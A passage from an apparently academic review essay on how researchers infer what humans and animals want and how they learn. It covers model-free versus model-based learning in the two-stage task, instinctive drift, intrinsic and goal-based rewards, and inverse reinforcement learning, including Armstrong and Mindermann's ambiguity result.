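Partial instructions may not be enough, either. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, 21 people were told that the coloured shape they chose at the first stage would affect what came next, but they had to discover whether its colour or its shape mattered. As a group, they showed model-free learning but no detectable model-based learning.

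People can also learn a task's structure without using it to make choices. In the first session with the circles, people pressed the second key after about 399 milliseconds when the transition was common and 514 when it was rare. Like the mice that licked after the wrong tone, at some level they had learned what to expect, even though their choices gave no clear sign of it. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found a similar gap between knowledge and choices by recording how people moved a computer mouse.

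### The case for a real model-free component

Castro-Rodrigues and Akam don't accept that wrong models explain the choices people made before the explanation. They tried three model-based agents with incorrect beliefs, and all three fitted the data worse than the standard models. This is some evidence for real model-free learning, at least in people given no instructions, though three wrong models are a small sample of the possible ones.

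The magic-carpet result has also proved hard to repeat. When 59 students in Madrid did the same task with the same instructions, their choices looked like a mixture again. Excluding the students who had failed a question about the instructions made no meaningful difference. In another group of 59, the options stayed in fixed positions on the screen, so the same choice always needed the same key press. Payment had a somewhat stronger effect on repetition in this group, as one would expect if habits attach to particular movements. But the evidence for the increase was modest, and the fitted model-based weight didn't differ between the groups.

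The disagreement with the original result is limited to the model-based effect, which was weaker in Madrid than in the original magic-carpet group. The overall effect of payment, the supposed mark of model-free learning, was not reliably larger in Madrid. With only 24 people in the original group, chance could account for part of the difference. A reanalysis in *Active inference and the two-step task* found stronger model-based effects in the carpet and spaceship data than in other datasets, but it used the same participants, so it can't show whether new ones would behave the same way.

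A comprehension test cannot rule out a wrong model either. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* adopted the magic-carpet instructions and added a seven-question quiz to make sure participants understood them. A quiz like this catches the misunderstandings its designer thought of, but someone could answer every question correctly and still feel that one of the carpets was unlucky.

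Other evidence for a model-free component doesn't depend on how people read instructions. Miranda (2019) trained two rhesus monkeys on a two-stage task and found signs of both model-free and model-based learning over a very large number of trials. The monkeys had no instructions to misread, though they could still have formed a wrong model from experience. In *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, volunteers took levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, on one occasion and a placebo on another. The drug seemed to strengthen their use of a model to decide which earlier action to credit for a reward, without directly changing either kind of learning. Because each volunteer took both, a fixed misunderstanding of the task would not easily explain the difference.

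Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, also treat model-free learning as real, and ask when people rely on it. Their 140 participants began each trial with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. A model-based learner who finds treasure on the red planet will head there from either pair, while a model-free learner only comes to favour the particular ship that led to it. (The structure resembles the odour task in which Song's rats failed to carry over what they had learned about a well.)

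Participants learned which ship went where before they started, and had 25 practice rounds. For the next 125 trials, one group saw the same pair as on the previous trial 80% of the time, and the other group saw the pairs alternate 80% of the time. Both groups then did 125 trials with an even mix of repeats and alternations. The group that had mostly seen alternation made more use of the shared structure, by a small to moderate margin (0.4 standard deviations). In simulations, model-based learning earned more points when the pairs alternated, but made no clear difference when they repeated.

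Everyone had learned where the ships went, so ignorance of the transitions is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. People seem to have adjusted how much they used a model they already had. A low model-based weight could therefore mean that a person has the wrong model, or that they have the right one and have found it isn't worth the effort.

A high weight is ambiguous too. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed through simulation that model-free strategies can look like model-based ones under certain conditions. For example, someone could learn the habit "after a payment on the pink screen, choose B" without using a model of where B leads. The habit works because that person's state representation includes which screen last paid, which the standard model-free learner's does not.

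On balance, the evidence supports Feher da Silva and Hare's warning that the usual analysis can mistake confused planning for habit, and better instructions often help. Their stronger claim, that people in this task have little or no model-free learning, has less support, and it is too early to accept it, especially after the results from Madrid.

### When is a poor choice a mistake?

The argument also matters for experiments that claim to find flaws in human judgement. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) propose that a researcher may attribute a loss in performance to bias only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best choice from the information participants received.

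To apply the test, a researcher has to specify what could be true, what the participant sees, how the two are related, which actions are available and how each action will be scored in each case. The best choice is the one with the highest expected score given what the participant has seen. That choice can turn out badly without being a mistake, as when someone sensibly takes an umbrella and it stays dry.

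One of their examples concerns whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a delay at 15%. Booking scores 1 point if the flight is on time and −4 if it is late, while not booking scores 0. Booking then has an expected score of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, so a rational person books. But if the researcher never mentions the penalty, a cautious participant might guess that it is −10. Booking would then have an expected score of 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65 for that person, so it would be rational not to book. The researcher would record this as an error, even though the participant had correctly solved a different problem.

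Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

By this standard, the volunteers who began with the circles made no demonstrable mistake when they simply repeated what had been rewarded, because nobody had told them that the two sides mattered. Their third session is a less clear case, because Hullman and colleagues allow researchers to convey the rules through examples, and several hundred trials provide many of them. A rational learner would probably have noticed the 80% pattern by then.

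Someone who hears the full rules and misunderstands them still had enough information, so the test lets a researcher count the resulting loss as a real failure. But the person may have failed to understand the instructions rather than failed to plan, and a researcher can't tell which from the score alone. The test also assumes that participants who know the scoring rule want a high score.

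## Do subjects want what the experiment rewards?

An experimenter who calls a choice a mistake usually assumes that the subject wanted the reward on offer. In *Extrinsic rewards, intrinsic rewards, and non-optimal behavior*, Karayanni and Nelken (2022) challenge this assumption. Experimenters normally judge behaviour by the extrinsic reward it earns, yet animals of many species often do things that earn nothing. Researchers commonly treat such behaviour as noise and often exclude animals that don't reach the required score.

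Karayanni and Nelken suggest that some of these animals may be choosing well by a different standard, which combines extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. For example, a rat that stops to sniff a corner of its box gets less water per minute. But if it also values finding out what is there, stopping may be its best choice. An experimenter who excludes rats for stopping too often will be left with those whose wants happen to match the task.

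Psychologists have long known that animals will work without an outside reward. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) traces the term "intrinsic reward" to the observation that monkeys would spend long periods solving complex puzzles without being rewarded. It also describes experiments in which children fetched objects efficiently when an adult just asked for them, but added needless steps, such as following a pattern on the floor, when asked to do it playfully.

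However, intrinsic reward can explain too much. If a researcher assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the animal did and 0 to everything else, any behaviour becomes optimal. The explanation is useful only if it predicts something new, such as what the animal will do when it is hungrier.

### Animals that delayed their own food

Keller and Marian Breland were psychologists who trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reviews 14 years of this work, with more than 6,000 animals from 38 species. The Brelands were surprised by how often a well-trained animal stopped doing what it had learned.

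In one display, a pig had to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" several feet away, and usually got food after delivering four or five. At first the pigs carried the coins quickly and neatly, but over weeks or months, one pig after another slowed down. A pig would drop a coin on the way, push it along with its snout, toss it in the air, pick it up and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins about 6 feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day.

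The Brelands trained a raccoon to put coins into a metal box. It could deposit one coin, though it was reluctant to let go. When it had to deposit two to get food, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned nothing, so the Brelands gave up on the display. They also trained chickens to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide to get food, but about one in five began dragging capsules back into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

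The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because each species drifted towards the way it handles food in nature. Pigs root, raccoons rub and wash their food, and chickens break open seed pods. The new behaviour took more effort than the trained one and delayed the food. The pigs had already done the task correctly for weeks, so they probably knew the rules.

It is less clear that the pigs *wanted* to root. If a pig simply enjoyed rooting and weighed this against food, a hungrier pig should have rooted less, because food was worth more to it. The Brelands at first suspected that the pig wasn't hungry enough, but when they made it much hungrier, the rooting grew stronger. This counts against the simplest intrinsic-reward explanation. A defender could reply that hunger also makes rooting more enjoyable, but they would be adding that assumption to fit the result.

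JoVE's teaching page *Instinctive drift* explains this behavior without a separate desire. The raccoon learned to associate coins with food, so it began to treat the coins as it would treat food. If the same happened to the pigs, it would make sense that hunger strengthened their rooting. Association probably doesn't fully explain the chickens' behavior, however. They had pecked stationary capsules off the slide without trouble, and most of the chickens that went wrong did so only after the capsules started rolling towards them.

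### The reward paradox

The Brelands' animals also raise the question of what makes anything rewarding. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield argue that reinforcement learning doesn't answer it. In the standard theory, the agent receives reward separately from its observations. A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man, for example, receives each change in the score through a dedicated input. A person playing the same game sees the score only as digits on a screen, and has to care about them to find them rewarding.

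Juechems and Summerfield doubt that animals have a separate input for reward. The taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace is a sensation like any other, and the animal has to infer its value for itself. Reinforcement learning theory treats reward as something that arrives from outside, but for an animal all reward must be intrinsic. They call this the "reward paradox".

One reply is that evolution has fixed which sensations are rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger and fatigue. But a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous about an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. A theorist could treat hunger as part of the agent's environment, but moods and moral beliefs are harder to treat that way.

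They propose instead that an agent keeps track of its current state and a desired state, or setpoint, on several scales at once. Reward is how much closer an outcome brings the agent to its setpoints. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food. In a simple version of the model, its distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. A unit of water cuts this to √(2² + 1²), about 2.24, so the water is worth 0.93. A unit of food cuts it only to 3, so the food is worth 0.16. Once the animal is no longer short of water, more water is worth nothing and the unit of food is worth 1.

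This may explain why experimenters can usually ignore the problem. If an animal lacks only water, every unit it drinks brings it one unit closer to the setpoint, so the value to the animal equals the volume the experimenter delivers. They are no longer equal once the animal stops being thirsty, but by then the experimenter has normally ended the session.

Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to human goals such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. This makes the theory harder to test. A researcher can measure how much an animal has drunk but not how far someone is from their desired moral worth, and so could pick whatever setpoint fits the person's choices. Experimenters can avoid this by deciding in advance what the person's goal will be.

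### Pictures that count as success

In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021), participants used feedback to learn which actions to choose. The feedback was either numeric points or unfamiliar fractal patterns, some of which matched the participant's current goal. People could learn from the patterns, and brain scans also showed reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine.

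The patterns had never led to food or money, so an ordinary learned association with reward can't explain why they worked. But people learned less well from them than from points. Molinaro and Collins repeated the comparison in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* to find out why.

Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, of vegetables for example. In some blocks, the correct key produced "+1" and a wrong key "+0". In others, each trial began with two fractals labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal". The correct key then produced the goal fractal without its label, so the person had to remember which one it was. In the first experiment, with 90 people, the two fractals were new on every trial. People chose the correct key 79% of the time with points and 65% of the time with fractals, where guessing would give 33%. In the second experiment,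 another 93 people saw the same two fractals throughout, and they chose correctly 79% of the time with points and 76% with fractals.

Limited memory seems to explain much of the gap, which shrank from 14 percentage points to 3 when people no longer had to memorise a new goal on every trial. Forgetting which fractal was the goal explains little of it, because participants had to press an extra key to "collect" each success and rarely collected the wrong image. Those who collected less accurately with fractals than with points also didn't show a reliably larger gap in learning. Motivation may account for part of what remains, since people reported that points felt more rewarding than goal images.

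None of this explains why the fractals worked. They may have become rewarding, but a person could also take the goal fractal to mean "that was the right key" and remember the key without finding the image rewarding. The accuracy scores fit both accounts, so the main evidence that the images acted as rewards comes from the brain scans. But Molinaro and Collins note that the expected signal for fractals was not statistically significant in one part of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, although comparisons across the whole brain found no difference between fractals and points.

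In the repeated version, participants received course credit for their time, so the points were hardly more of an extrinsic reward than the fractals. Participants could tell from either one that they had succeeded at something the experimenter had asked for. These experiments therefore show how readily people take on a goal that someone gives them, even a meaningless one, but not what people want when nobody gives them a goal.

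### Wanting the best option available

In most choice experiments, the task is to pick the most rewarding option, so reward and success go together. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, separated them by asking people sometimes to pick the best option and sometimes the worst. People chose faster among valuable options when they had to find the best, but tended to be slower when they had to find the worst. If reward itself sped up decisions, they should have been faster in both tasks. Brain activity also mostly reflected how well the options fit the current goal, although Frömer and colleagues could still detect a separate signal of expected reward.

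Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, argue that people bring a goal of this kind to ordinary learning tasks. They start from the well-known finding that a result feels better or worse depending on the alternatives. The largest data set they reanalysed, from an experiment by Bavard and colleagues, had 800 participants. One pair of symbols could earn participants 10 points and another pair 1 point. In each pair, the better symbol gave points 75% of the time and the worse one 25%.

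After learning the pairs, people chose between the worse 10-point symbol, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better 1-point symbol, worth 0.75. They picked the 10-point symbol only 42% of the time.

The usual explanation is range adaptation, which rescales each outcome by the smallest and largest outcomes in its context:

rescaled reward = (*r* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Winning 1 point out of a possible 1 then counts for as much as winning 10 out of a possible 10. Molinaro and Collins's alternative keeps the points but adds an internal reward for success:

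learned reward = *ω* × *ir* + (1 − *ω*) × *r*

Here *r* is the number of points, and *ir* is the intrinsic reward for choosing the best available option. The intrinsic reward is all or nothing, and full success is assumed to be worth as much as the largest extrinsic reward in the task. The weight *ω* runs from 0, for someone who learns only from points, to 1, for someone who learns only from success.

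Suppose *ω* is 0.56, the average estimate for these participants, and someone wins 1 point by picking the better 1-point symbol when the other symbol would have given nothing. Success is worth 10, so the learned reward is 0.56 × 10 + 0.44 × 1 = 6.04. A win of 10 points would count as 10. If a choice that earns no points also counts as a failure, the 1-point symbol averages 0.75 × 6.04 = 4.53 and the worse 10-point symbol averages 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The person will therefore tend to choose the symbol that earns fewer points on average.

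Range adaptation predicts the same preference, with averages of 0.75 and 0.25, so we can't tell from the preference alone which explanation is right. Statistical comparisons between the models were not decisive either. The goal-based model did better for these 800 people and slightly better in a second data set of 75, but range adaptation did slightly better in a third data set of 60.

Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment for which the two models make different predictions, and recorded those predictions in advance. Participants learned about two sets of three symbols. In both sets, the low symbol gave about 14 points, the middle one about 50 and the high one about 86. Sometimes all three were available and sometimes only two. In pairs, the first set's middle symbol appeared only with the low symbol, while the second set's middle symbol appeared only with the high one.

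Both middle symbols are worth 50 points and come from sets with the same range. Range adaptation rescales both to (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 0.5, so people should like them equally. But only one of them is ever the best option available. The average estimate of *ω* in this experiment is 0.46. At that value, a person who picks this symbol over the low one learns from a reward of 0.46 × 86 + 0.54 × 50, or about 67. A person who picks the other middle symbol when the high one is available gets no intrinsic reward and learns from 0.54 × 50 = 27.

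The 50 participants behaved as the goal-based model predicted. When they finally had to choose between the two middle symbols, they chose the first one 76% of the time. They also rated its value at about 56 out of 100 and the other's at 39. A second group of 55 people showed the same preferences.

This is much better evidence than a close fit to old data, because the experiment could easily have turned out differently. Range adaptation can still explain the result if each pair counts as its own context. The first middle symbol would then be at the top of a range from 14 to 50, and the second at the bottom of a range from 50 to 86. To address this, Molinaro and Collins ran a control experiment with another 50 people in which the third symbol and its outcome stayed on the screen but nobody could select it. The preference remained, which weakens the range-adaptation explanation, but people might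 still have ignored a symbol they couldn't choose.

The result also doesn't show that the extra signal comes from a goal. Hayes and Wedell proposed another model, which values outcomes by their rank among the others in their context. It might also favour the first middle symbol, and Molinaro and Collins leave a direct comparison to later studies. In the simplest tasks, an older model that doesn't include goals reduces to the same formula as Molinaro and Collins's model. There is good evidence that people learn from something like "this was the best one available" as well as from points, but they may not have set choosing the best option as a goal.

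If choosing the best option available is a goal, it was a sensible one while people were learning about the pairs, because it called for exactly the same choices as collecting as many points as possible. The two called for different choices only when the experimenter mixed symbols from different pairs, just as the rats in the box with the lamps differed only after someone moved the lamps. People also seem able to adjust. Molinaro and Collins cite an experiment by Juechems and colleagues in which the effect shrank once participants had experience choosing between options from different contexts.

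### Simplifying the rule for success

People working towards a goal also have to recognise when they have reached it. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) propose that people first hold the goal in working memory, the small store of information they can keep in mind at once. With practice, they reduce it to a simple rule, such as "all the goal images are purple". They can then store the rule in long-term memory and apply it without effort, which frees working memory for the rest of the task.

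Six experiments tested this, again with pictures, three keys and images as feedback. The first, with 54 people, varied the number of goal and nongoal pairs in a block from one to four. The current pair appeared at the start of every trial, so nobody needed to remember the others. People still learned the keys less well as the number of pairs went up, though they recognised the current goal just as accurately. They seem to have been trying to keep track of all the goals. But similar images may also have interfered with one another in memory, which would produce the same decline even if nobody used a simplified rule.

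The second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of images fixed. Each block used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in, and four of them were goals. In some blocks, a single feature identified the goals; for instance, every filled figure was a goal. In others, the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Identifying these takes all three features, since any two leave an even chance that a figure is a goal. People learned the keys better in the blocks with the simple rule, by 3 to 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

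If people had stored each image separately, the two kinds of block should have been equally hard, because both had the same number of images, shown equally often. People made more errors recognising goals under the complicated rule, but a clear difference in learning remained after the researchers accounted for those errors.

The other four experiments mostly dealt with rival explanations. Two reanalysed the earlier data from people who saw either new fractals on every trial or the same two throughout. In the fifth, showing goal images more often within a block did not improve learning. In the sixth, people learned less well when an image could be a goal on one trial and a nongoal on another than when it kept the same label, even though the number of goals and how often they appeared were the same. This suggests that people did not simply read the goal off the screen each time.

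Limited memory is part of this theory, so it isn't a rival explanation. The harder question is whether people store a simplified rule. A complicated rule may just take more attention to apply, which leaves less for remembering the key. That would explain the second experiment without anything moving into long-term memory.

Reaction times give some support to the idea of a stored rule. When the same figures returned in later blocks, people took about 316 milliseconds to collect a success, compared with 422 earlier, and the improvement was greater with the simple rule. People who recognised success faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in it. But Molinaro and Collins point out that better learning could cause the faster recognition, since someone who already knows the right key expects to see the goal image. They also don't yet have a formal model of how people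 find the simple rule.

The simple rules in these experiments were always correct, so people lost nothing by relying on "filled means success". Molinaro and Collins have not tested what happens when the simple rule is only nearly right. If people still adopted it, they would have a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal during training but can differ from it elsewhere. They compare this with what philosophers call value capture, in which someone comes to pursue a simple measure instead of the richer value it was meant to represent.

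The experiments with goal images are also less informative about people who didn't accept the assigned goal. Across the two earlier experiments and the first two described here, the researchers excluded 96 of the 384 participants (25%), for reasons that included missing too many trials and giving the same response more than 15 times in a row. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply to less attentive participants. Elsewhere, they mention that participants probably have the goal of finishing as fast as possible. Some of the excluded people may have been pursuing that goal instead of the assigned one. An experimenter could test this by fixing the length of the session, so that someone who only wants to leave early would have no reason to rush.

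## Can an agent's goal and representation be inferred from its behaviour?

Someone who suspects that a subject doesn't want the reward on offer can try to infer what it does want from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain what an agent did. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model learning in animals and people and to find reward functions that would make machines behave well. A reward is often more useful than a record of actions because it also applies in situations that nobody has observed.

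Many rewards explain the same actions. Suppose a rat in the box with the lamps presses under the red lamp every time. An observer can't tell from this whether the rat values a pellet at 1 or at 10, or values only the click. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour, and that researchers don't agree on how to choose one.

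Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best or which outcomes the agent prefers. The observer can remove some of the ambiguity by changing the environment, for instance by moving the click to the other lever. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that if the observed environments follow sufficiently different rules, an inferred reward will carry over to new environments even when the observer hasn't fully identified it.

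Beliefs add a further ambiguity. A rat that always presses the left lever may believe that this lever brings food, or it may know that the food depends on colour and simply like the left lever. An observer who assumes the rat knows the rules will conclude that it likes the left lever.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how severe the ambiguity is when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward into a policy *π*, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

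Even then, the observer can't rule out any reward at all. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns the one into the other. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces *π* will do. For the rat that presses under the red lamp, the candidates include these:

| How the rat plans | What the rat wants |
|---|---|
| It does whatever brings the most reward | Pellets |
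| It does whatever brings the least reward | To avoid pellets |
| It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what it does |
| It ignores rewards | Nothing |

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward together. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanations in the last two rows of the table are nearly as simple as the policy, because a programmer can build them from it in a few lines. The explanation in the second row is almost exactly as simple as the one in the first, since it only adds a minus sign to the planner and another to the reward.

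A sensible account of a person, by contrast, has to include how large each of their biases is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers have been found to change what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make a sensible account longer than the silly ones.

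They present this last step as a conjecture. The measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. But the minus signs are a problem even without the conjecture. If the sensible account were the simplest, its exact opposite would be about as simple, and a machine that served the opposite reward would do the worst thing possible.

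People still judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. Nobody can derive these from behaviour alone, but in many cases they are easy to supply. For example, a biologist who sees a thirsty mouse run to water can reasonably reject the idea that it hates water and plans badly. In subtler cases, it is harder to know which assumptions to make, and the choice can determine which goal is inferred.

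The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If one option is worth 2 and another is worth 1, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time. This allows for occasional slips, but not for someone who makes the same mistake every day. If a commuter takes the long way to work because she wrongly believes the short road is closed, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she enjoys the long way.

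### A rational agent with the wrong model

Inverse rational control is designed for agents like this commuter. It assumes that the agent does what is best according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The method infers the agent's reward and its model of how the world changes together. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) contrasts it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers only the reward, and inverse optimal control, which infers only the model. The researcher tries out a model and a reward, computes how probable the observed actions would be for a rational agent that had them, and adjusts both to make that probability as high as possible.

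*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied the idea to foraging. An invented example shows why a forager's beliefs and goals are hard to separate. Food appears in a box at random moments and stays there until a rat collects it. Rat A thinks food has a 5% chance of appearing in any second and makes the trip once it believes the box is at least 40% likely to contain food. Rat B thinks the chance is 10%, but it dislikes the trip more and waits until it is about 65% sure. After 10 seconds, A puts the chance of food at 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, and B puts it at 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Both rats therefore set off after 10 seconds, although they differ in what they believe and in what they want.

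The researcher can tell the rats apart by giving them new information. Suppose that on some trials both rats learn from a tone that the box already has a 30% chance of containing food. Rat A now waits only about 3 seconds, while rat B still waits about 6.6. The effects of a faster assumed refill rate and a stronger dislike of the trip cancelled out in the first test but not in the second.

This works because the researcher already knows what kind of model the rats have. As the 2019 version of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* explains, the method assumes that agents know the basic structure of the task and may be wrong only about its parameters. If a third rat believed that a timer refilled the box every 10 seconds, the method would look for the refill rate that fitted it best and never find the timer. Likewise, the four-state and six-state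 models of the odour task differ in structure, so a researcher would have to write down both before any fitting could choose between them. (Some methods do infer an agent's construal, the simplified version of the situation that it plans with, along with its reward.)

In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) fit a model to an agent's behaviour, calculate what a rational agent with that model would believe at each moment, and then look for those beliefs in the agent's neural activity. Pitkow, a co-author, describes how they tried this on an artificial neural network trained to forage. They inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour and then found the patterns of activity that represented them. This is a useful check because researchers can inspect an artificial network far more completely than a brain. It is less informative about animals that violate the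 assumption of rationality.

Inverse rational control was made for agents like Feher da Silva and Hare's confused planners in the two-stage task. But it would also model someone who repeated a rewarded choice out of habit as a planner with a strange belief or an unusual preference. A researcher couldn't use the method to settle whether people have habits, because it assumes they don't.

### What does a mouse want in a maze?

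Recent work on animals has mostly tried to allow for goals that change. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) analysed recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a maze in the dark for seven hours. The maze had 127 junctions and end points, one of which had a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds.

The method assumes that the mouse has a small number of intentions, each with its own reward, and follows one of them at a time. It starts with a guess at the rewards and estimates how likely each intention was at every step. It then uses those estimates to improve its guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. A small neural network tracks the mouse's path so far, because an animal may give up or change its mind only after a series of events.

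With three intentions, the method found one reward that drew the mouse to the water, one that drew it back to the entrance, and one that spread it around the outer parts of the maze. Sheng and colleagues named these water, home and explore. Two earlier methods had found the same three in these data. The new method predicted the mice's moves better, scoring −0.65 against −0.73 for the most recent competing method. If the score is an average per step, as its size suggests, the new method typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, compared with about 48% for the other.

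Sheng and colleagues chose to model the mice with three intentions, partly because the maze had two obvious events, drinking and going home. The fit kept improving as they added more, from −0.65 with three intentions to −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. It also kept improving when they applied the same method to people steering a robot arm, but they reported four intentions there because with five or more the segments became too short to name. Choosing the number this way is reasonable for getting a readable result, but it selects for goals that the researcher can recognise.

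The researchers also chose the states. In this analysis, a state is a place in the maze, and each intention assigns values to places and moves. A mouse that wanted water the whole time, but knew that the port stays empty for a while after each drink, would leave the port, wander about and come back. One goal could explain this behaviour if the states included the time since the last drink, but with places alone, the mouse seems to switch from wanting water to wanting to explore. Some of the switching between goals could therefore come from the researchers' choice of states.

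Better prediction doesn't guarantee a better account of the goals either. Sheng and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated agent that headed for one corner of a grid but became more likely to give up each time it met a barrier. Their method predicted the agent's moves best, but a simpler method with only one reward estimated the value of the agent's main goal about as accurately, with an error of 2.06 against 2.40 for theirs. The simpler method did worse on the goal the agent followed after giving up, with an error of 6.74 against 5.60.

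Nobody knows a mouse's real goals, so some researchers have looked for evidence outside its behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards for mice that wandered around an arena without being rewarded, and compared these with recordings of dopamine in the striatum. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred reward accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in dopamine. This suggests that the method detected something real, since it didn't use the dopamine data, but it can't confirm the inferred goals in any detail. Dopamine neurons respond to prediction error, so even a perfect account of what the mice wanted might match the recordings only loosely.

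*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also studies mice in a maze and mice moving freely, but shows inferred rewards only for its discrete experiments, because its method can't do the necessary calculation for the others. Here too, someone has to divide the animal's world into states before inferring what the animal wants.

### States that follow from the goal

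Amir, Niv, Langdon and Tiomkin reverse this order in papers published between 2023 and 2025. Their theory of telic states starts with the goal and derives the states from it. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people group things by the purpose they serve. Someone who wants a drink will count various objects as cups because each can hold water, even if they have little else in common.

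Amir and colleagues illustrate the theory with a walk to the park. Six routes lead there from your home. If you only care about arriving, all six are equally good, so they form a single telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, your new goal splits the same six routes into two telic states, those that pass your favourite café and those that don't.

*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2024) also sets out the formal version, which uses probabilities. An experience distribution gives the probability of each possible sequence of observations and actions. A goal *g* compares any two distributions, *A* and *B*, and *A* ⪰ *B* means that *A* is at least as good as *B*. If *B* ⪰ *A* also holds, the two are equally good, written *A* ~ *B*. A telic state is a complete set of equally good distributions. In a fixed environment, each policy produces one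 distribution, so the goal also sorts policies into telic states. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to pass the café has a different distribution from someone who always passes it, and may belong in a different telic state.

Real agents can't notice tiny differences in probability, so Amir and colleagues let an agent treat two distributions as equal when their chances of success are within some tolerance. They don't discuss that distributions compared this way may not sort into separate classes, which the definition of telic states requires. Suppose the tolerance is 10 percentage points, and three ways of choosing a route bring coffee with chances of 50%, 58% and 66%. The first counts as equal to the second, and the second to the third, but the first and third differ by 16 points, so they don't count as equal. Fixed cut-offs, which they use in one of their examples,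 avoid this problem.

If the theory is right, it would simplify inference, because an observer who found the agent's goal would also know its states. But it doesn't remove the ambiguity between wants and beliefs. A walker who never passes the café may not want coffee, or may wrongly think the café has closed.

### What the odour-task rats were after

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, tried the theory on rats doing the odour task that Song and colleagues studied. Amir, Niv and Langdon's fuller version of *States as goal-directed concepts* (2024) gives each rat's record a score:

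score = [*β*₁ (big − small) + *β*₂ (short − long) + *β*₃ (right − left)] / *N*

The brackets contain three differences in counts: big amounts minus small ones, short delays minus long ones, and the rat's nose pokes into the right well minus those into the left. *N* is the length of the record. The three weights describe the rat's goal, and their squares must add up to 1 because otherwise larger weights would always give a higher score. Amir and colleagues call the score the goal alignment coefficient. For each rat, they look for the weights that maximise it over all of that rat's records.

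Finding these weights takes no search. Divide the three differences in each record by its length and average them over the records, which gives three numbers, *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃. The average score is then

*β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃

This is the dot product of two arrows, one made of the weights and the other of the average differences. It equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The weight arrow has length 1 and the other arrow is fixed by the data, so only the angle can change. The score is highest when the two arrows point the same way:

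*β*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ / √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃²)

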